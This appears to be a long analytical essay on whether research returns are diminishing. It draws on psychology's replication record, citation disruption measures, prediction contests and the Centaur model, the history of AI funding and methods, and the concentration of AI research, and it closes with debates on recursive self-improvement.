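*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the best-known check on published findings. For this project, 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, using the original materials where possible and asking the original authors to review their plans. For 21 of the 42 positive results in cognitive psychology, the new study also found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The same was true for only 14 of the 55 positive results in social psychology.

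Chance alone can't explain so many failures. The new studies were large enough to have, on average, a 92 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. If the original estimates had been accurate, about 89 of the 97 positive results should have recurred, but only 35 did. On average, the effects were also about half as large as in the original studies. For the cognitive papers from the Journal of Experimental Psychology, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

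Cognitive psychologists may have done better partly because they often test the same person under every condition, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Across both fields, 47 percent of simple effects replicated, but only 22 percent of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Many theories of cognition depend on interactions, so the 50 percent figure may overstate the evidence for them.

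The Open Science Collaboration tested one result per paper, usually from the last experiment, and rarely repeated studies that needed expensive equipment or unusual participants. A failed replication may also result from an unnoticed difference in procedure.

A low replication rate does not by itself show diminishing returns. If half of all results are reliable every year, the stock of reliable findings is half the published total, but it grows at the same percentage rate. In the formula for research returns, this is a low θ. Returns to writing papers would fall if the replication rate fell, so the rate's change over time matters more than its level.

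*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, giving each paper equal weight. In psychology, results replicated for 49 percent of 58 papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications. The main results do not include a separate figure for cognitive psychology. Across all the social sciences, the replication rate showed no significant trend by year of publication.

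The gap between this 49 percent and the 36 percent that the Open Science Collaboration found for 2008 is weak evidence that psychology improved, because the two projects sampled different journals and kinds of study. With so few papers, a gap of 13 points could also easily arise by chance.

### Signs of improvement

Replications are slow, so some researchers have tried to estimate reliability from the papers themselves. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a machine-learning model on the text of several hundred studies that others had already tried to replicate. They then scored more than 14,000 papers published between 2000 and 2019 in six leading journals. Average scores rose between 2010 and 2019, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*.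 Personality research had an estimated 55 percent chance of replicating and developmental psychology 36 percent, with cognitive psychology in between.

Medical Xpress's *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023) reports that experiments scored lower than other studies on predicted reproducibility (0.39 versus 0.50). This matters for cognitive psychology, which relies heavily on experiments. But an experiment can show that one thing causes another, which a survey may leave unclear even when it reliably finds a correlation.

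These scores are weak evidence about trends. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that some papers appeared more than once in the training data, and that the model's predictions also varied with writing style. If psychologists changed how they write after 2010, perhaps by describing their methods in more detail, the scores could rise even if the results were no more reliable.

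Bogdan uses a simpler measure based on p values. A p value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p value is below 0.05. Bogdan calls a significant result "fragile" if its p value is 0.01 or more. In the 240,355 articles he analyzed, the share of significant results that were fragile fell from 32 percent in 2004–2011 to nearly 26 percent in 2024, and it fell in every subfield. The 2024 figure is about what we would expect if every test examined a real effect and had an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

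The same share can arise in other ways, however. According to freerangestats.info's *Power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025), the proportion of significant results that should be fragile depends on the circumstances. Suppose 70 percent of a field's significant results come from tests that were almost certain to detect a real effect, and 30 percent from tests of effects that do not exist. About 3 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second would be fragile, which again gives 26 percent overall. A field in which 30 percent of the significant findings are false could therefore have the same share of fragile results as one in which all of them are true.

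Bogdan checked his measure against 113 replication attempts. It predicted the outcome with 64 percent accuracy, which is too low to judge a single paper but high enough to be informative about thousands. Two very different methods thus suggest that reliability has improved since about 2010. The direct replications neither confirm nor contradict this, and none of the evidence suggests that cognitive psychologists' results are getting less reliable.

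### What larger studies buy

A psychologist who recruits 250 people where a predecessor recruited 90 puts more effort into each finding, but the finding is also more likely to be right. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and each true effect is 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows what they can expect from comparing two groups of equal size.

| Design | Studies | True effects found | False positives | Share of findings that are false |
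|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people per study | 100 | 9 | 4 | 30% |
| 250 people per study | 100 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| 90 people per study, same total number of people as the 250-person design | 278 | 26 | 11 | 30% |

If most of a paper's cost is labour, as Almaatouq and colleagues estimate, the first two designs cost nearly the same, and nearly tripling the sample doubles the number of true effects found. If most of the cost is participants, the fair comparison is between the last two designs. The small studies find eight more true effects but also seven more false ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a false finding does, which can be large if other laboratories spend years trying to build on it.

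The table assumes that researchers run one analysis per hypothesis and report its result. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one produce many more false positives. If a fifth of the false hypotheses in the 278 small studies produced positive results, there would be about 44 false positives instead of 11, and most of the positive findings would be wrong. Declaring the analysis in advance prevents this, but it may look like lower productivity because fewer studies get positive results.

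Larger samples also make published effects look smaller. In a study of 90 people, an estimated effect must be at least 0.42 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.3, every significant result will exaggerate it. With 250 people the threshold falls to about 0.25, so published estimates can be closer to the truth. Bogdan found that reported effects have generally become smaller since 2004. More accurate estimates would produce at least part of that decline, so the decline alone doesn't show that psychologists have used up the large effects.

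Increasing the sample size does bring diminishing returns, because the uncertainty of an average falls only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. This was equally true in 1950, so it is not evidence that ideas in psychology have become harder to find. Psychologists may simply be putting in more effort to meet a standard of proof that their predecessors did not meet.

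### Citations and disruption

A different kind of evidence comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers had become less disruptive since 1945. They used an index that measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it was based on, or alongside it:

disruption = (N − B) ÷ (N + B + O)

N is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B is the number that cite both it and its sources, and O is the number that cite only its sources. Suppose that in the five years after a paper on memory appears, six papers cite only that paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources. Its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1, when every later paper cites both the new paper and its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new one.

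Park and colleagues applied the index to about 25 million papers. In the social sciences, which include psychology, the average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant. The average fell because the number of other papers grew, much as in Alexander's example of insights that deserve a page in a textbook.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that errors in the data produce much of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show that later papers cite both the paper and its sources, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Many such papers have references that the database failed to record, and this happens more often with older papers. Suppose 45 percent of papers in an early year have no recorded references and the rest score 0.05 on average. The overall average is then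 0.48. If the share without recorded references later falls to 1 percent, the average drops to 0.06, although nothing about the research has changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant even with their critics' preferred data and method. They added that the critics' dataset contains nearly three times as many papers without recorded references as their own. Their reply is reasonable evidence that some decline occurred, but weaker evidence that it was large, because with millions of papers even a tiny change is statistically significant. Reference lists have also grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite a paper's sources and so tends to lower its score.

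Even a perfect index of disruptiveness would be an odd measure of progress in cognitive psychology. Newell wanted psychologists to build on each other's results until the results fitted together. A theory that unified a hundred experiments would score near −1 if later papers cited it together with those experiments, while a fashionable new paradigm would score near 1 if it led psychologists to forget them. Castellacci and colleagues note that some economists accept that disruptiveness has fallen but deny that research has become less efficient.

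### Predicting choices

Prediction is closer to what most people mean by progress, and research on risky choice has the best record of it. Since about 2010, Ido Erev and colleagues have held contests to predict how people choose between gambles, such as 3 dollars for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4 dollars. The organisers run experiments and publish some of the results. Contestants then submit programs that predict the choices in further experiments, and the program with the smallest error wins. Contestants have to predict numbers before seeing them, which is the kind of risky test Meehl wanted.

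For their 2015 contest, Erev and colleagues collected 14 well-known anomalies, cases in which people don't choose the option with the highest average payoff. Psychologists had explained these with several theories. Erev's group reproduced all 14 with one model, called BEAST. It assumes that people are highly sensitive to the average payoff but also imagine a few possible outcomes of each gamble, and that they have four other tendencies, including pessimism and a wish to avoid regret. Variants of BEAST predicted the new experiments well. This was progress by two of the standards for psychology, because one theory accounted for findings that had previously required several and also predicted new results.

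A program that combined BEAST with machine learning won the 2018 contest. The psychological theory still helped, because it supplied the features of a gamble for the program to consider when it had only a few hundred gambles to learn from.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested the effect of more data by training several neural networks on the large collection of choices between gambles that they published in 2021. One network had to follow the form of prospect theory but could learn the exact shape of its curves. Another could value each gamble in any way, as long as it valued the two separately. The least restricted network could consider both gambles together. With little data, the more restricted networks did better because theory made up for the missing evidence. With all the data, the least restricted network predicted best, so how much people value a gamble must depend partly on the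 alternative.

No theory can predict such data perfectly. If 16 people face a choice on which the whole population would split evenly, the share choosing each option will typically differ from 50 percent by about 12 percentage points. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a theory's "completeness", the fraction of the possible improvement over guessing that it achieves. If guessing has an error of 0.10, the theory 0.04 and the best possible predictor 0.02, the theory is 75 percent complete.

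By this measure, prospect theory was about 95 percent complete on one set of simple lotteries, so further work could bring only tiny gains there. When Peterson and colleagues tried a wider range of gambles, they found much more for a theory to explain. The shrinking gains on a narrow set of problems are a ceiling effect, like those on AI benchmarks, and a poor guide to the returns on studying choice in general.

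### Centaur and its critics

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues extended this approach to many other tasks. They collected 160 experiments on memory, learning, decision-making and other subjects, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices in total, and rewrote each experiment as plain text. They then further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, to predict what each participant would do next, and called the result Centaur.

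Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it had not seen, and it beat established theories of particular tasks in nearly every experiment. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made. The specialised theories assigned 57 percent, barely more than the 56 percent from Llama, a language model, before its extra training for psychology. These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes. Centaur also predicted behaviour well when the experimenters changed a task's story or structure.

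For most of these tasks, researchers don't know how far predictions are from perfect. To estimate the limit set by noise, they need many people to face the same situation, but in most learning experiments each person's situation depends on their earlier choices. In two experiments that allowed an estimate, Centaur exceeded the limit. This is possible because the limit applies to predicting people in general, while Centaur also uses a person's earlier answers and can adjust to that person's habits.

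Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task descriptions from Centaur's prompts and found that it could often still predict people's choices from their earlier responses. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions with misleading ones, such as an order always to choose a particular option, and Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. A person who understood the new instructions would have behaved differently. Centaur may therefore predict behavior in some experiments well without representing what the participants were trying to do.

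Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur does not share basic human limits. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Other researchers had Centaur take part in experiments, making choices and receiving feedback, and found that its behaviour often diverged from people's. Predicting the next choice in a human record is easier, because each prediction is based on the person's actual earlier choices rather than the model's own.

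These failures count heavily against the claim that Centaur is a unified theory of cognition, the kind Newell wanted, because a theory that allows people to recall 256 digits is wrong about memory. They count less against the finding that existing theories miss much predictable behaviour, since Centaur's success on new participants shows that people's behaviour does contain these patterns. Some of the patterns may be of little interest, though, such as a tendency to press the same key twice.

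Psychologists can therefore use a large network to measure what a theory leaves out and to improve the theory. After Peterson and colleagues found with their unrestricted network that people's valuations depend on both gambles, they built a simpler model that switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities. It predicted choices nearly as well as the network. Binz and colleagues did something similar with choices between products that experts had rated. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory missed, and found that people sometimes relied on the most trustworthy expert and sometimes counted the favourable ratings. A revised theory combining both strategies matched Centaur's accuracy on the task, and psychologists can read it in a few lines.

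## Other explanations of a slowdown

Progress per researcher can fall even when easy ideas remain, although many people conclude from such a fall, as seen in chips and crop breeding, that researchers have used them up. Other possible causes include some of the barriers that Papert listed, such as a lack of money or trained people. To distinguish each of these causes from a shortage of easy ideas, one needs to identify an effect that it would produce and the shortage would not.

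### Lost funding

If funders leave a field, it loses researchers and progress slows, but each remaining researcher should achieve about as much as before. Progress should also recover when funding returns, even if nobody has had a new idea. If ideas run out, each researcher achieves less even while funding continues.

American AI was especially exposed to funding cuts because it had very few sponsors. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most US funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s came from one military agency, ARPA (later DARPA). At MIT, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a programme on shared computing, went to AI with few conditions. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Popular histories group this restriction with Lighthill's review, published in Britain the same year,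 and call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter".

The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). By his count, membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23 percent a year. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered, but he suspects that their staff, who later wrote the memoirs, mistook their own troubles for the whole field's.

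Membership measures interest more than effort, since anyone could join. Still, if the number of people working on AI grew at anything like that rate, Haigh's correction rules out a loss of funding as an excuse for symbolic AI's disappointing results in the 1970s.

AI did go through a winter in the late 1980s. DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent roughly an extra billion dollars on it over ten years, but by the end of 1987 it had abandoned the programme's flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle. Companies lost interest in expert systems at about the same time. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and took until the early 2010s to recover. Federal funding for computer science research as a whole, however, rose from less than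 $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council.

Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining XCON and its other expert systems by 1989, and Haigh argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that few other companies could afford anything similar. Buyers left because the product cost too much to keep running, so poor returns at least partly caused the loss of money.

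Yet research in other parts of AI did well during the same winter. The ratings of chess programs kept rising. In 1988 Judea Pearl published his work on Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain beliefs as linked probabilities, and in 1996 a manufacturer put neural networks that read handwritten digits into its cheque-sorting machines. The method that had disappointed its sponsors hurt the rest of the field more through its reputation than through its failure.

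### Too little computing power or data

A good idea may be useless until computers are fast enough or someone has collected enough data. If that explains a slowdown, old methods should start to work with little change once the computers or data are available, which should not happen if the field is running out of good ideas.

IBM's statistical speech recognition fits this description well. By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each one. Training text was also hard to find. The group's best source was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech with the same basic approach.

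In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train neural networks of several layers by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust each connection. The method needed large amounts of data and computing power, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. Researchers also invented new types of network during those years, so better hardware was not the only reason for the later success.

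DARPA made the same assumption about expert systems in its Strategic Computing Initiative. It expected existing expert systems, language programs and vision programs to be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hardware improved by a factor of many thousands, but handwritten rules never again became the main approach to AI. A shortage of computing power had held back neural networks and statistical speech recognition, but expert systems had a different problem.

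### Spent methods and successive S-curves

A method can run out while the field that uses it does not. People who study technology often draw the life of a method as an S-curve, with slow early progress, a steep middle and a flat top. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

performance = K ÷ (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

K is the method's ceiling, m is the year in which the method reaches half of that ceiling, and g controls how steep the middle of the curve is. Growth is nearly exponential well before year m, but even large efforts bring almost no gain well after it.

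Suppose an established method has a ceiling of 100 and reaches half of it in year 10, while a newer one has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches half of it in year 25. With g at 0.5 for both, the old method scores 92 in year 15 and the new one scores 7, so almost any sensible researcher would stay with the old method. In year 20 the scores are 99 and 76. In year 25 the old method is just below 100 and the new one has reached 500. The best available performance therefore rises by only 7 points between years 15 and 20, then by about 400 in the next five years.

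This account predicts that progress will jump after researchers change methods, and that a rival method will improve quickly while it still performs badly. Both happened in speech recognition and translation when statistical methods replaced rules. Neural networks also looked hopeless for a long time. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed attempts to build learning programs from random networks because "none of them have met with any degree of success".

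In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about science as a whole. They accept that researchers make the easy discoveries first, but argue that new fields such as genetics and computer science keep providing more of them. In their view, running out of easy discoveries can at best partly explain slowdowns within a field.

The S-curve explanation works far better in hindsight than as a forecast. Anyone can describe a slowdown as the flat top of one curve and predict that another will follow. The early part of a logistic curve also looks almost the same whatever its ceiling, so it is hard to tell from a method's early results where its progress will stop. A better method may exist, like a taller tree for Dreyfus's climber, but progress with the current method is no evidence that it does.

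### When a breakthrough absorbs the field

S-curves also do not explain where the next method comes from. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that a successful method makes its successor harder to find. They say a new method combines existing ideas, including some that the dominant method has ignored. If nearly everyone works on the dominant method, fewer people develop the other ideas, and the field explores fewer directions than it has researchers.

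Lu and colleagues compare this with the history of Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing in the millennia after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In models of cultural evolution, such losses result from a shrinking number of people from whom others can learn. AI has an enormous number of researchers, but Lu and colleagues think that concentration can have the same effect as isolation. In their account, the difficulty of making progress depends on how researchers spread out, whereas standard accounts of exhausted ideas attribute it to the ideas themselves.

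To test this, they collected 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive words, those frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They counted the papers for each word and measured how unequal the counts were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when a few words account for nearly all the total. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, even through the deep-learning boom that began in 2012. It rose to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Inequality in citations rose too, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

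The rise is evidence of concentration, but the coefficient measures only relative shares. The table applies it to small imaginary fields.

| Papers on each topic | What happened | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Starting point | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | Half the work on four topics moves to the fifth | 0.40 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | Newcomers all join the fifth topic | 0.40 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | One paper opens a new topic | 0.08 |

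Only the second row describes a field that is losing variety. In the third row, every old topic has as many papers as before, and in the last row, a new idea makes the field look more concentrated. The argument about depletion depends on a change like the one in the second row, but a rising coefficient is also consistent with the third. AI's rising share of computer science papers is ambiguous in the same way. It went from 40 percent to more than 55 percent between 2017 and 2025, but if the total number of papers grew by more than a third in those years, the number outside AI did not fall.

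The movement of researchers is more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues gave each author a yearly label (AI, systems or theory) based on the subject of most of their papers, and found 918,862 changes of label. Of these, 53.8 percent were moves into AI, so more people entered AI than left it. But AI gained people in every year of the data, so the inflow began long before the transformer. The AI label is also broad, covering fuzzy logic and QR codes as well as neural networks.

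Lu and colleagues find that researchers are most likely to move at a career age of 31.8 years, counted from their first publication. They describe the people who move as mid-career, but researchers at that stage are quite senior.

They also report that reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. This might be because crowding has made it harder to match papers with experts, but part of the fall may come from a change in which conferences the data cover. Judging from their list of conferences, nearly all the reviews from before 2021 come from a single conference, and dozens of others were added later.

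### Counting nouns as ideas

The claim about exhaustion rests on a different measure, in which each noun counts as an idea. Software extracts the nouns from each title and abstract and reduces them to their basic form. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. An idea becomes active when its noun is first stable. It becomes inactive after three years in a row in which the noun isn't stable, though it can become active again.

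The share of newborn ideas jumped after a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest in 2012, and again after the transformer, then declined each time. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas rose roughly along an S-curve to a higher level than before, then dropped below the curve's fitted ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The number has begun to bend downwards again in the period of large language models, although Lu and colleagues consider the years since 2022 too few for a firm conclusion.

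They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology. The number of new nouns grew as cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules, became widespread, and a smaller peak followed AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Academic laboratories developed the microscopy, so the pattern does not depend on companies setting the agenda.

Whether these patterns have much to do with progress is doubtful, for several reasons.

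A noun can be counted as new without anyone having a new idea. Suppose one paper in 20,000 uses a certain word. In a year with 100,000 papers, five use it, which is too few to count. In a year with 400,000, twenty use it and it counts as stable, although its share of papers hasn't changed. A breakthrough that attracts many authors will therefore produce a wave of new "ideas" simply because there are more papers. This bias makes the later falls more interesting, since they happened while the field was growing.

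First appearances also normally decline as a collection of text grows. If authors drew words at random from a fixed vocabulary, most of the common words would appear in the early years, and later years would contain fewer and fewer new ones. This explains a gradual decline but not the jumps in 2012 and 2017.

Words and ideas often don't match. An old word given a new technical meaning adds nothing to the count. For example, the transformer relies on a mechanism called attention, but both "transformer" and "attention" were ordinary nouns long before 2017. Conversely, "covid" or the name of a popular product would count as a new idea if enough abstracts mentioned it. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with noun phrases, which should catch some of the combinations that single nouns miss, and got similar patterns. Authors' writing habits may also have changed since 2022, because many now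 use the same few language models to help them write.

The fitted curves are weak evidence. Each has six adjustable numbers, including the year when the decline begins and its speed. The AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, contains at most six yearly counts. A curve with six adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any six points, so a good fit is hardly evidence of an S-shape. At most two cycles have been completed after AlexNet, which is too few to establish that each new cycle is exhausted faster.

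Incomplete data may also explain part of the most recent downturn. A noun is stable in 2024 only if ten papers also use it in 2025, but the data come from a copy of the database made in December 2025, and databases take months to list all of a year's papers. Some nouns will therefore have missed the threshold, which lowers births and may raise deaths in the last year of the series.

The best way to test whether the noun count tracks progress is to compare it with measures of performance. Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizons both began growing faster while the number of active ideas appeared to start falling. A field can evidently make rapid progress while its vocabulary stops growing, perhaps because researchers are improving the ideas they already have.

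Lu and colleagues could reply that they are concerned with the next method rather than the current one. Their strongest example is deep learning, which came from a minority whose approach most of the field had abandoned. If everyone had worked on expert systems in the 1980s, nobody would have been ready to use the computing power of 2012. The other two breakthroughs on their list support their argument less well. Large language models are transformers trained on much more text, so they came from concentrating on the dominant method. AlexNet, the transformer and the chatbots of 2022 also arrived about five years apart, with no sign that the gaps are growing.

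Independent evidence shows that attention can narrow while output grows. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI use slightly reduced the range of topics, by 4.6 percent. For computer science, the concentration after 2017 is well supported, but the idea that it will slow future progress is still a hypothesis. That hypothesis would gain support if the transformer's successor took much longer to arrive than the transformer did, or came from one of the neglected areas.

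### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who uses the formula for research returns) proposed another explanation in 2009. People must learn a body of knowledge before they can add to it, and that body keeps growing. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) summarises the argument as saying that past success makes new ideas harder to produce because each generation needs a longer education. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower subject and working in teams.

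Jones found in American patents that inventors were becoming older at their first success, specializing more narrowly, and working in larger teams. A shortage of new ideas would not by itself cause the first two trends. His explanation also predicts that research should get easier when a new method makes old knowledge unnecessary.

Longer education alone has a small effect. If training ends at 30 instead of 25 and people retire at 65, a research career shrinks from 40 years to 35, or by an eighth. Team size matters much more. If an advance that one person could once make now needs four specialists, output per researcher falls fourfold. That is still far less than the 18-fold fall in chip research, so the burden of knowledge could explain at most part of it.

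Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee are more optimistic. They believe that most innovation recombines existing ideas and that it is limited by how fast people can process those ideas, which better tools could change.

In AI, the burden of knowledge has sometimes become lighter. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's work on speech, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Improving a statistical recogniser required less knowledge of grammar than writing rules did. But researchers do seem to be tied to what they have learned. In Lu and colleagues' data, each further year in the same subfield lowers the odds that a researcher will switch to AI by about 18 percent, other things being equal.

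### Duplicated work and publishing incentives

A field may also waste its effort. Suppose 100 laboratories each pick one of 100 untested ideas at random, and a tenth of the ideas are good. Because some laboratories pick the same idea, they test only about 63 ideas between them. If they publish only their successes and choose at random again the next year, they will test about 24 more. If they also publish their failures, they can avoid repeating them and will test about 34 more.

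This kind of waste depends on the number of researchers and the rules they work under, so changing the rules should raise returns quickly, without any new discovery. If the ideas had run out, changing the rules would not have this effect.

In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) blame a publishing system in machine learning that mostly rewards methods with better scores. Researchers tend to drop methods that don't beat the record, so others may spend time and computing power on the same failures. Checking another researcher's method earns less credit than proposing a new one. The paper mentions competitions in which the winners' gains were smaller than the random variation in the scores, and a review of 2,212 studies on diagnosing Covid with machine learning. The reviewers examined the 62 most promising studies and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

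Publishing more papers may also slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who argue that when a field publishes too many papers for anyone to read, researchers fall back on the famous ones, and new ideas are less likely to get noticed.

Attempts to fix peer review can have side effects. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers a round while the others submit about two. Without the rule, the five have 5 percent of the weight when reviewers are chosen, before any matching by topic. With the strongest version of the rule, they have about a third, and the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, and its result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers care much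 more about their own tastes than about quality.

Psychology has come closest to testing these explanations. After the failed replications of the early 2010s, many journals asked for larger samples and for study plans registered in advance, and the share of fragile results fell. Because several reforms happened together, nobody knows which one mattered. In machine learning, publishing incentives probably explain much of the wasted effort in universities. They have less influence on the leading companies, which build most of the important models and do not depend on conference papers.

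### Goals that harden

People may also stop giving a field credit for what it has already done. If researchers move to a harder problem whenever they solve one, the goal always looks equally far away. People would then constantly complain of failure even though progress was steady on any fixed scale. If the field were becoming exhausted, progress would slow on that scale too.

AI has several times lost credit for work that went by another name. In the 1990s companies kept using encoded rules but called them "business logic" instead of expert systems. IBM did not regard its speech recognition group as doing AI, and researchers who trained neural networks mostly called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Someone who judged AI in 1995 only by work still called AI would have missed much of what the field had produced.

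Chess provides the clearest evidence because its rating scale never changed. Ratings rose steadily for decades, even after Dreyfus declared that programs had reached their limit. Researchers replace AI benchmarks as scores approach their ceilings, so people who remember only the latest test can similarly underestimate progress.

Goals can also become easier. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that his colleagues had given up on general intelligence in "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Goals that become harder explain only disappointment, not a fall in productivity on a fixed measure such as transistors per chip.

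### Results that fail to reach the market

The last explanation concerns the economy more than the research. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk argued that ideas have become harder to sell but no harder to find. If researchers breed a better seed and farmers don't buy it, yields stay flat, and an economist who measures ideas by yields will conclude that the research failed.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring the number of ideas from growth. The average number of patents American companies get per dollar of research has risen by about 50 percent since 1977, although the figures vary so much that the true change could be zero. It should have fallen if ideas had become harder to find. Companies also produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier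 patents but resembles later ones.

The gains in stock price that follow a patent have shrunk. The essay links this to research finding that more productive American companies no longer take as much business from less productive ones. Nobody has shown why, but possible reasons include the power of established companies, regulation and poor investment decisions.

Patents are a debatable measure of ideas. Companies also file them to block competitors or to protect themselves in lawsuits, and if they do this more often, the count rises without any change in research. The falling stock market value of a patent could mean that markets reward inventions badly or that the average patent is worth less. The breakthrough count partly guards against the second possibility, but it depends on the wording of patents and so shares some of the problems of counting nouns.

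Even if Fort and colleagues are right about the economy, their explanation doesn't apply to the best-documented cases. Chip makers sold their denser chips, so market failure can't explain why each doubling of chip density took more researchers. Nor can it explain a similar pattern in pure science, which has no market. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s through the 1980s, they rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although the number of researchers had grown enormously.

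In the history of AI, expert systems fit the explanation best. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON profitably, but most buyers of similar software lacked the skilled staff to use it. Relational databases, which also began as an academic idea whose practicality was in doubt, became standard in business during the same years. They succeeded more widely partly because they did not need a team of specialists to rewrite their rules every year.

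The table lists each explanation with the prediction that sets it apart from exhausted ideas.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost funding | Productivity holds up, and progress returns with the money | Weak for the 1970s; in the 1980s disappointment came before the cuts |
| Too little computing power or data | Old methods succeed later with little change | Strong for speech and neural networks, poor for expert systems |
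| A spent method | Progress jumps after a change of method | Strong for speech and translation, but only in hindsight |
| Attention fixed on one method | Breakthroughs take longer to arrive as attention narrows | Attention narrowed after 2017; no delay so far |
| Burden of knowledge | Later first successes, narrower specialties, larger teams | Found in patents; new AI methods sometimes lightened the burden |
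| Duplication and publishing incentives | New rules raise returns quickly | Some support from psychology; little bearing on AI companies |
| Hardening goals | Progress stays steady on a fixed scale | Strong for chess, irrelevant to chips |
| Failure to reach the market | Inventions per dollar hold up while growth slows | Some support from American patents; fails for chips |

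## What falling returns imply for AI that improves AI

Nearly all explanations of slowdowns assume that people do the research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines did it. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People who doubt this forecast often cite diminishing returns. If every improvement takes more work than the last, even a very intelligent machine may improve itself more and more slowly.

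Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti made this kind of argument in 2012 and called it "the slowdown hypothesis". They found none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but they doubted that achieving it would start runaway progress, because they thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested the opposite.

This was a badly timed assessment of where AI was heading. AlexNet won its image recognition contest the same year, and rapid progress in speech, translation and language followed. But researchers, money and computing power all grew quickly too, so the progress since 2012 doesn't show that returns stopped diminishing.

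### Evolution as a precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that improve AI systems, replied in the same volume. He thought diminishing returns to intelligence, though easy to postulate, were hard to reconcile with history. If each gain in intelligence took far more evolution than the one before, the step from Australopithecus to modern humans should have taken much longer than the step from the first brains to Australopithecus. It took a few million years, while the earlier step took about 500 million.

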